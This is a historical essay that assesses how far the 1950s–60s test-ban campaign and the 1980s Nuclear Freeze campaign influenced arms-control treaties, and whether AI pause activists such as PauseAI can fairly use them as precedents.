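# Are the Nuclear Freeze and test-ban campaigns a good model for AI safety activism?

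## The campaign against nuclear testing and the treaty of 1963

The test-ban campaign of about 1954 to 1963 and the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s were mass movements against nuclear weapons. Test-ban campaigners demanded an end to nuclear explosions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left them legal underground. Freeze campaigners wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In 2026 people campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development adopted the word "freeze" and cited the Nuclear Freeze march of 1982 as proof that mass protest can restrain a dangerous technology. The precedent's value to them depends on whether the nuclear campaigns changed arms control and whether AI is enough like nuclear weapons for the lesson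 to apply.

### How to judge a movement's influence

A protest movement may put its subject on the public agenda without changing what leaders say. Leaders may change their rhetoric and still refuse to negotiate, talks may end without a treaty, and a treaty may leave the arsenals as large as ever. Judging a movement fairly therefore means looking separately at the public agenda, leaders' rhetoric, the opening of talks, the terms of treaties and the size of arsenals.

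In each case we need to estimate the protests' counterfactual influence, which is the probability of the outcome with them minus its probability without them. Suppose, for illustration, that a test-ban treaty by 1963 had a 60 per cent chance with the campaign and a 45 per cent chance without it. The campaign then added 15 percentage points, which would be a remarkable achievement for volunteers, even though the treaty might well have come anyway. Historians can't observe the second probability, so they have to infer it from what officials told one another in private, the order of events, and whether a treaty's terms match the campaigners' demands or somebody else's. Later testimony is weaker evidence, because both activists and diplomats tend to remember their own work as the part that mattered.

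### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958

On 28 February 1954 (1 March local time) the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The weapons testers expected a yield of 8 megatons, the equivalent of 8 million tons of TNT, but got 15. In May, a military analysis found that fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger human life (National Security Archive, 2003). Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation exposure contributed to the death of one of them.

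*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), drawing on the historian Robert Divine's account of the test-ban debate, reports that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and that by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that collects in bone, was turning up in wheat and milk. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran US nuclear weapons development, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about strontium in the food supply. The campaigners were right to worry. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

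Much of the early opposition came from scientists. The British physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the US government was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete end to testing, which 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks and which grew to 11,000 signatures worldwide within months, according to *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023). The same year Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which became the most important American test-ban organisation. SANE worked mainly through newspaper advertisements, famous supporters and friendly politicians, but it held one large rally, at Madison Square Garden in May 1960, after which five thousand people marched to the United Nations.

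The campaign's best claim to have influenced governments is the opening of test-ban talks in 1958. President Eisenhower had complained to his National Security Council in May 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he saw a moratorium as a way to put pressure on the Russians. But his administration was divided, and nothing happened for four years. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests unilaterally. The following month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked a panel of advisers whether further refinement of nuclear weapons was worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and argued that inaction could cost the country its alliances with Japan, Germany and Britain. That summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric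 explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five. On 22 August, a day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three powers carried out last-minute tests before negotiations opened on 31 October.

Dulles was speaking privately to people he had no need to impress, and he was unsympathetic to the peace movement, so his remarks are much better evidence than anything a campaigner said afterwards. But they don't establish whose pressure he was feeling. He worried chiefly about opinion abroad, which Soviet diplomats worked to inflame. Alexander Akalovsky, a US diplomat who took part in the talks, remembered big demonstrations in 1958 "especially in England, less so in this country", in interviews published by ADST, an oral history archive for American diplomats. Eisenhower also had a strategic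 reason to agree. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told him in March that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a halt would preserve an American lead. A worldwide outcry, of which SANE was one part, probably made a moratorium in 1958 considerably more likely.

By late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted the moratorium to continue, but it did not last. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists the problems in the talks: technical doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to beat the other "in the court of public opinion". The last of these is awkward for the campaigners, since the public concern that brought governments to the talks also gave them a reason to play to an audience. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators had only two issues left to settle, the number of inspections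 and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing under pressure from his own military, over which Western protesters had very little influence. The United States followed within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

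### From Women Strike for Peace to the Senate

The return of testing led to a new and angrier organisation, Women Strike for Peace. SANE had damaged itself in 1960 by barring communists from membership after a senator accused it of harbouring them; Pauling was among the directors who resigned. In September 1961 Dagmar Wilson invited a few women to her Washington home, and they used phone trees and chain letters to call a one-day strike for 1 November. Organisers estimated that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part, but *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) notes that the movement's own historian could not verify the figure. The group adopted "Pure Milk Not Poison" as a slogan, urged boycotts of fresh milk, lobbied Congress constantly and sent fifty women to the disarmament talks in Geneva. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned its leaders in December 1962,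 supporters brought their children and handed the witnesses roses, and the hearing made the committee look foolish.

By then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and Cousins had begun to act as a go-between. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican. Cousins visited President Kennedy first, in November, and Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that the United States wanted a test ban. In December Khrushchev talked with Cousins for more than three hours, and five days later he sent Kennedy a long letter about a test ban.

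The two governments then disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow, in which foreign experts would check whether a tremor had been an earthquake or a bomb. Khrushchev believed that Kennedy would accept two to four a year, and had persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three. The Americans considered eight to ten sufficient, though Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev felt cheated. Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963, and after six hours of conversation Khrushchev accepted that there had been "an honest misunderstanding" and said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech offering the Russian people an end to the Cold War. He also wrote a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen drew on.

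Kennedy delivered the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June and announced a halt to American atmospheric tests and a new round of talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Early in July he publicly accepted the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Cousins ran the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Kennedy had set up to win over the Senate. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than the two-thirds required.

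### Who or what produced the treaty

The leading advocate for the movement's influence is the historian Lawrence Wittner. In *Looking Back*, he argues that citizen activism helped both to start the negotiations and to finish them. He credits SANE and its sister organisations with creating the concern behind the moratorium, and Cousins with breaking the deadlock of 1963. Accounts from inside the government support him. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Cousins's April visit "helped to make history", and Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger thought that the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, went further, giving the credit for persuading Kennedy to support the treaty to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, and "not to the arms controllers inside government".

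Wiesner was one of the arms controllers inside government, so he had no obvious motive to give others the credit. But his remark, published in *Science* in 1970, is about Kennedy's state of mind, which other insiders remembered differently. James Goodby, the diplomat who drafted most of the treaty, told ADST that Kennedy arrived in office with no real interest in arms control and acted largely because he admired the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, whom Goodby called "the unsung hero of the whole test ban". (Goodby used to pass his own ideas to Kennedy through the British embassy, so he has a stake in this version.) The British marchers may have pushed Macmillan, in which case protest influenced Kennedy indirectly, but Goodby's account does not settle whether they did.

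The dates are more telling than any of these recollections. On 27 August 1962 American and British negotiators offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties, one banning all tests and one banning all but underground tests. The Soviets refused both, but eleven months later they accepted the second with what Goodby described as very minor changes. Public pressure in the West was intense at both dates. By August 1962 SANE was five years old and Women Strike for Peace had been marching for most of a year. This pressure can help explain why the West made the offer, but not, by itself, why the Soviets changed their answer.

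Several other things had changed in between. The most obvious was the missile crisis, and Goodby thought there was "clearly a lot" to the view that coming so close to nuclear war had sobered both leaders. After the crisis, both sides also gave some ground on inspections. Khrushchev, who had insisted since late 1961 that each country rely on its own instruments, accepted two or three visits a year, and Kennedy was willing to go as low as five. They never closed the gap, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. The Soviet quarrel with China had also grown much worse. Averell Harriman, who led the American team in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese, who were certain to refuse it. Another change was Kennedy's speech at American University. If Cousins deserves the credit for it, a movement leader influenced the outcome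 while it was in doubt, though by private persuasion and with a president's blessing. Wittner concedes that Cousins was unusually well connected, but replies that leading a movement magnified his influence. That seems right, but Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev were also exchanging secret messages, and it is hard to know how long the deadlock would have lasted without Cousins.

Fear that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries gave both governments a motive for the treaty that had little to do with protest. In March 1963 Kennedy said that he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and he and his advisers worried most about China. Soviet leaders worried about West Germany, and about an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet that might bring the Germans closer to the bomb. Trachtenberg (2021) argues in *My Story* that the German nuclear question lay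 at the heart of the Cold War, and in *A Constructed Peace* that a fairly stable peace took shape only once the powers had resolved it. If he is right, the test ban looks like one part of a bargain among states. Time's *Cold War*, a report from the summer of 1963, described the West German government's alarm that the Moscow talks would raise East Germany's standing.

But neither motive fits the treaty very well. Harriman and his British colleague gave only lip service to the European non-aggression pact that the Soviets wanted alongside the ban, and Khrushchev ignored American hints about joint action against China's nuclear programme. A government intent on stopping proliferation would also have wanted to ban underground tests, since a country without the bomb could develop one that way. Some of Kennedy's advisers saw this but still "believed it was worth a try". The treaty did stop the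 three signatories from producing the fallout that had frightened people since Bravo.

The campaign seems to have had the most influence on the public agenda and the decision to open talks. It probably also mattered in the Senate, since the National Security Archive credits years of activism, as well as White House lobbying, for the treaty's wide public approval. The evidence supports a smaller role in the 1963 breakthrough itself, and the case for that role depends mostly on one man.

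### Why the ban was only partial

The treaty banned the tests that people feared for their fallout, but those tests were also easier to police, which is a second explanation for its scope. An explosion in the open air scatters debris across borders, where other countries can collect it. An underground explosion leaves little evidence beyond a seismic signal, which can resemble that of a small earthquake. A ban on underground tests therefore needed inspectors, and Khrushchev hated the idea. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". On the American side, Goodby and his colleagues judged that the Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty with only three inspections a year.

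Part of this dispute rested on a mistake. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts announced that telling bombs from earthquakes would be much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. The analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error, and by then the American demand for more inspections had damaged the talks.

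The people running the weapons programmes also wanted to keep testing. In September 1958 Edward Teller, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was already looking for a treaty that would allow underground tests. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until someone solved the verification problem, which was almost exactly what the powers signed in 1963. Dulles turned him down because he thought the world would blame the United States for abandoning the complete ban. Public opinion thus protected the campaigners' goal of a complete ban, but only until that April, when Eisenhower offered the Soviets a version of McCone's plan. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated the treaty in the Senate, agreed to support it only on conditions that included further underground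 testing.

### What happened after 1963

The three signatories, which had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, complied with the treaty and stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed. France held 50 atmospheric tests, the last in 1974, and China held 23, the last in 1980.

Testing continued after the treaty. According to Boyer, some of the American bombs were fifty times as large as the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States tested more often in the five years following the treaty than in the five leading up to it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the moratorium covered more than half of the earlier period. Underground tests went on for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2013). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* (2013) suggests that an early enough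 total ban could have prevented the development of warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. By the 1970s the United States was building missiles that could carry up to sixteen warheads.

Hardly anyone protested. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem; by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, attracted twenty-five in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Boyer gives several reasons. The treaty looked like progress, and the risk of war may have fallen as relations improved. Television had nothing to show because nobody could see the tests. Enthusiasm for nuclear power softened the image of the atom, and the theory of deterrence, that each side's weapons existed to stop the other from using its own, made large arsenals seem almost reassuring. The most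 important reason was the Vietnam War. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and proliferation were item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters. Three years later the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

In 1975, the physicist Bernard Feld granted that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but called it "an arms-control disaster". Even Wittner, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus (2023), accepts that popular pressure to halt testing declined once fallout was no longer a major worry. He argues that the treaty made up for this by showing that arms control was possible, and that it led to the later agreements and the eventual fall in the number of warheads. It is plausible that the treaty showed arms control was possible, but Wittner gives it a lot of credit for cuts that came decades later, after an arms race it had done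 nothing to slow.

Feld goes too far in the other direction when he calls the treaty a "disaster", because he assumes that a better one was available. By June 1963 the talks on a complete ban had failed over inspections, and the likely alternative to a partial treaty was more atmospheric testing. Refusing the partial treaty would have been better for the campaigners only if continued fallout had kept the public angry long enough to win a total ban. That seems unlikely, given how completely the Vietnam War absorbed the peace movement from 1965. The powers did not sign a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

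## The Nuclear Freeze campaign and Reagan's arms control, 1980–1991

### Forsberg's Call

Randall Forsberg, who started the Freeze campaign, began her career as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that a dispute over inspections had prevented a complete test ban. The Americans had insisted on seven a year and the Soviets on three. "Why not compromise on five?" she wondered, according to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter from a history of the 1980s.

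By 1979 arms control was in trouble again. The Senate was reluctant to ratify SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet long-range weapons, and both countries were developing missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles before launch. Several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons on its own. In December, Forsberg told a meeting of activists that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*).

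Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. It proposed a halt that covered nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft whose main purpose was to deliver them. Reductions would come after the freeze. Forsberg noted that the superpowers already had some 50,000 nuclear weapons, could destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour, and planned to build 20,000 more. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982). She was right to insist on "bilateral". In one New York Times/CBS poll, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze, but roughly as many opposed one that would leave the Soviets ahead.

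### From Massachusetts to the Senate

The freeze first went before voters in November 1980, when activists led by Randall Kehler put it on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won by about three to two and carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day, and the freeze carried 30 of the 33 communities he won, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

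Reagan then won the campaign more support than any organiser could have. He sharply increased military spending, and in October 1981 he said that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings endorsed a freeze. The same month, two senators, the Democrat Edward Kennedy and the Republican Mark Hatfield, introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. On 12 June, about 750,000 people (Macmillan's estimate) or nearly a million (Wittner's) marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. By either estimate, it was the largest political rally the country had seen.

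That autumn ten states voted on a freeze, and nine approved it, Wisconsin in September and the other eight in November. Arizona rejected it. The District of Columbia and 34 of 37 cities and counties also approved it. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), a study of the movement and Reagan's missile-defence plan, cites the campaign's own totals of 11.6 million votes for and 7.9 million against. None of these votes bound the government. California's measure, which passed by 52 per cent to 48, only required the governor to write to the president.

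Congress was harder to win over. The best record of the votes is the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, published in 1985. On 5 August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. After Democratic gains in the midterm elections, it passed one on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149. But opponents had added many amendments, including one to end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time, and both sides claimed victory. The resolution was non-binding, and Congress soon authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. On 31 October the Senate voted by 58 to 40 to set a freeze amendment aside.

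The superpowers never adopted or even negotiated a freeze. The Soviet Union endorsed the idea and proposed it at the United Nations in October 1983, but Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner, and few Americans paid attention. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states to Reagan, who took 59 per cent of the vote. Mondale never made arms control the main issue, so his defeat does not show that voters had turned against a freeze, but it left the campaign without an ally in the White House.

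### Was the proposal empty?

The columnist Charles Krauthammer objected that a freeze was strategically empty. According to the National Academies, critics of this kind argued that a freeze would leave both arsenals intact, including land-based missiles that a surprise attack could destroy, and would forbid either side to replace them with safer ones. They also argued that the Soviets could keep improving their air defences and submarine-hunting while the United States could not improve its bombers and submarines, and that the arms race would continue during the years it took to negotiate an agreement.

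Supporters replied that the danger lay in the next generation of weapons. The MX, the submarine-launched Trident II and the Pershing II were accurate enough to threaten Soviet missiles in their silos. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire them first. A freeze would stop such weapons before the Soviets matched them, and a ban on missile tests would gradually reduce each side's confidence that a first strike could work. Supporters also denied that the United States was behind. The Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles, but the Americans had more warheads.

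The administration's chief complaint was that a freeze would cancel the MX, the Trident II, two new bombers and the missiles planned for Europe. A proposal that did all that would have mattered a great deal, for good or ill, so "empty" was the wrong word for it. The doubts about negotiation were better founded, because the campaign never produced an authoritative text and its leaders disagreed about what to do with aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Some experts who shared these doubts endorsed the freeze anyway because they thought it would force Reagan to resume talks, and they understood its value better than its critics or its most literal supporters did.

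### The White House counter-campaign

In April 1982 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" facing the administration. The White House set up an interdepartmental group to fight the freeze, with members from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, chaired the group. In an interview that Wittner published in Boston Review, McFarlane said he had ordered everyone in the room, and all their deputies, to make at least four public appearances in the next thirty days. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans.

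McFarlane and Gergen were speaking long afterwards, but they had no reason to flatter the peace movement, and the memos of 1982 support their accounts. Their testimony establishes that the White House was afraid of the Freeze, but not that the fear changed policy, since the White House could have responded by just fighting the campaign harder.

Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the freeze movement, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated it. The Catholic bishops were a more delicate problem, because Catholic voters had helped elect Reagan. In November 1982 the bishops debated a pastoral letter that condemned the arms race and talk of "winnable" nuclear war, and they came out in favour of a freeze. The next month, an anonymous memo circulating in the administration proposed dividing the bishops by raising abortion. *Peace Through Strength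 or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011) shows that officials planned to use social issues in the same way with evangelicals, whom they wrongly assumed to be on their side when evangelicals in fact favoured a freeze by about three to one.

Reagan gave the freeze movement a more effective answer on 23 March 1983, a week after the House began its second freeze debate, when he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. He said this research programme for a missile shield could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who had sought a way to keep testing in 1958, had recommended missile defence to him the previous July as "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze advocates. Santese regards the speech as partly an attempt to take over the movement's language. Activists found it hard to organise against a research project, and after September 1984 Gallup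 stopped polling on the freeze and polled on missile defence instead.

The timing makes a political motive likely, but it can't have been the only one. The announcement surprised even George Shultz, the secretary of state, which would be odd if it were simply a product of the publicity effort. Reagan had also long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation.

### The zero option

In Western Europe the dispute was about American cruise and Pershing II missiles. NATO had decided in December 1979 to station them there from late 1983, in answer to the Soviet SS-20, and to offer talks in the meantime. Huge demonstrations against the plan began in 1981. Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate. Some called the allies' requests for talks "blackmail", while Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, thought the allies would not accept the missiles without talks. Reagan took Haig's side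 that May, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who distrusted arms control, supplied the negotiating position, known as the zero option: the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Haig objected that this was not negotiable, while Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, worried that the Soviets might accept. Thomas Graham, an official at the US arms control agency, later called the zero option "a formula for stalemate", which the administration chose so that talks would fail and the deployments could go ahead.

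Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, at an hour that suited European audiences. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a leader of the European disarmament movement. According to Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, Burt laughed and said that the administration had taken the idea "from your banners", meaning the ones that read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

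Burt was joking, and his remark would be weak evidence on its own. But Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and he mentioned the thousands of people in the streets. Even officials who denied that the proposal was a trick agreed that it responded to antinuclear feeling. So protest shaped the American offer, although Perle meant the offer to defeat the protesters.

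The protesters who may have influenced the zero option were Europeans. Santese finds that the White House worried much less about the American movement until 1982, and the Central Park march was still almost seven months away when Reagan proposed the zero option. The Freeze therefore deserves very little of any credit that popular protest gets for the proposal.

### What moved Reagan

George Bush said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," and credited "peace through strength" instead. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued something similar. Wittner replies that officials listened closely and made disarmament a priority because of public pressure, some of which reached them through Congress and the allies. Maar, working from White House files, also credits the movement. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, emphasise Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons.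 Maar thinks this explanation leaves out domestic politics. Others give the main credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985.

Meyer, in *How to Save the World* (2024), suggests testing such claims by looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests, because officials seldom admit to giving in to protesters.

Reagan's rhetoric passes this test easily. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, he declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters "I'm with you". His staff were then urging him to sound more like the movement, and an aide to the White House chief of staff argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of it without adopting "freeze language". The change was uneven. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983, but by January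 1984 he was speaking of common interests and a world without nuclear weapons.

Reagan probably did want to abolish nuclear weapons. In 1945, as an actor, he had belonged to a group with that aim. In the autumn of 1983 he told Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner quotes this as a sign of pressure, and Reagan's concern about arms control remaining an issue supports that reading. But the proposal itself supports Lettow, because a president who only wanted to calm the public would hardly have needed to offer abolition, an idea that horrified Shultz. Protest seems to have given Reagan a reason to act on a belief he already held.

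The Freeze's strongest claim to have influenced policy is the opening of strategic arms talks. Reagan had wanted to build up American forces before negotiating. In the spring of 1982 the analyst Steven Miller warned in *Nuclear Arms Control* that the movement could force the White House into strategic talks much sooner than it would prefer. In a speech on 9 May, 16 months into his presidency, Reagan proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START, which opened in June. Santese traces the speech to recommendations from the first meeting of the White House's anti-freeze group. The proposal is a good example of what the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that public pressure can push a government towards co-operation with an adversary.

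Both the April statement and the START offer came before the Central Park march, so the march can't have been the turning point. The pressure behind them came from town meetings, petitions, polls and the resolution in Congress. The prospect of the march may have mattered, since a White House aide warned in mid-April of big summer demonstrations.

Reagan opened arms control talks but finished his first term without a treaty. In his first START proposal, he demanded deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviets were strongest, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested renaming it "STALL". Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons when NATO began deploying its new missiles in November 1983.

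Congress also put some pressure on Reagan, withholding production money for the MX missile in December 1982. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the Freeze with stimulating this revolt and say that no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. Congress eventually paid for only fifty MX missiles. McFarlane recalled that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Some opposed the MX because nobody had found a convincing place to put it, but the Freeze made it much easier for members of Congress to vote against it.

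### The INF Treaty and START

Gorbachev and Reagan came close to sweeping agreements at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks failed over missile defence. In February 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that he would negotiate a deal on intermediate-range missiles separately from that dispute. According to notes of the meeting, he called the move "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". In December the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, as Reagan had proposed six years earlier in his "zero option".

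Wittner says that Gorbachev was following the advice of antinuclear activists, whom he met often. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes a related argument about Soviet decisions, stressing the role of scientists and doctors who had built contacts across the Cold War divide and found Gorbachev receptive. This is probably the most important way the movement contributed to the treaty, but it depended on one unusually open-minded man. Western activists had been just as ready to give advice before 1985, but Gorbachev's predecessors had not taken it.

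He had other motives too. Some of the new American missiles could reach Moscow in 12 minutes, as Forsberg herself pointed out in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. Supporters of the build-up can fairly say that the deployment gave the United States something to trade. If the European protesters had stopped it, or if a freeze had taken effect in 1982, the SS-20s would have stayed in place and NATO would have had no equivalent missiles to give up. The protesters helped to make zero missiles a negotiating proposal, and their failure to block the deployment may have made that proposal easier for the Soviets to accept.

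Military strength does not explain why Washington agreed to the treaty, however. Many conservatives hated it, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had supported the zero option only in the hope that the Soviets would refuse it. The offer was designed for show but had become a commitment, and Shultz thought that going back on it after defending it throughout the protests would be "political dynamite".

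Forsberg said that the treaty was largely a response to the popular movements in America and Europe. Wittner gives a similar account, but Peterson objects that it does not acknowledge the movement's failure to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Peterson offers little evidence for this failure, since his research mainly covers 1982 and early 1983. Even after the 1984 election, Shultz was still warning Reagan that Congress would not fund key weapons without serious negotiations. But Peterson is right about the Freeze as an organisation. Press coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the old test-ban group. Forsberg had noticed that Americans worry less once talks are under way, so the campaign had undermined its own support by helping to bring about negotiations.

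Gorbachev therefore deserves most of the credit for the INF Treaty, and Reagan deserves a good deal for being willing to make a deal once the Soviets accepted his terms. European protesters deserve substantial credit for what those terms were. The American Freeze campaign deserves some for keeping Reagan committed to arms control, but the treaty might well have happened without the campaign.

The Freeze campaign has a weaker claim to credit for START. Bush and Gorbachev signed that treaty in July 1991, nine years after the talks opened and five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Shultz and Frank Carlucci, Reagan's last defence secretary, said that the trouble with the MX had made them keener on an agreement, which gives the Freeze an indirect role in the treaty. But START resembled Reagan's programme more than Forsberg's, because it cut long-range arsenals without stopping either side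 from modernising what remained.

Wittner nevertheless concludes that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, because both countries had by then stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. This is too generous, because Forsberg wanted a freeze to halt an arms race between two hostile superpowers, and the halt came only when the Soviet Union was collapsing.

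## How AI campaigners took up the precedent, 2023–2026

### PauseAI's choice of precedents

The campaign to halt AI made little reference to the Freeze at first. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a Discord server, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. The group wants governments to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation that also lobbies for a treaty. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she says she saw an opening for it after a 2023 open letter called for a pause.

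PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists encouraging precedents, starting with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer. It also lists several weapons conventions, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a United Nations declaration against human cloning, but neither the Freeze nor the test ban. In 2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, made the group's case for a mass movement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They took their lessons in organising mainly from the American civil rights movement, where Ella Baker trained people who could then train others.

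The treaties PauseAI cites show that governments can agree to restrain a technology, but are much weaker evidence that protesters can make governments do so. Da Rui and Fournes concede that the moratorium on human cloning had no strong political constituency behind it. They think an AI pause needs one because companies and states have so much more to gain from developing AI. The Freeze would have been a better example of protesters influencing a superpower.

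### Harrison's estimates

In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, asked whether protesters had ever helped to hold back a technology comparable to AI. Harrison rejected the usual comparison with electricity and other general-purpose technologies, because lone tinkerers developed many of those, while a few very large companies are building AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison thought nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops, fossil fuels and CFCs were closer comparisons, and spent two to four hours researching each.

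Harrison estimated that the Freeze protests raised the probability of Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the treaties that followed by 5 to 15 points. If the INF Treaty had a 40 per cent chance without the protests, for example, an increase of 10 points, the middle of the range for the treaties, would have given it a 50 per cent chance. On those figures, even if the protests were followed by a treaty, there was a four-in-five chance that it would have happened without them.

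Harrison spent only a few hours on a question that historians have argued over for decades, and asked readers for corrections. One correction is that Reagan moved towards negotiations and softer rhetoric, never towards a freeze. Harrison also relies on Reagan's ambiguous remark to Shultz about offering Andropov the abolition of nuclear weapons, and the ranges Harrison calls "confidence intervals" are personal judgements. But Harrison was probably right that the protests influenced Reagan's change of approach more than they influenced the treaties.

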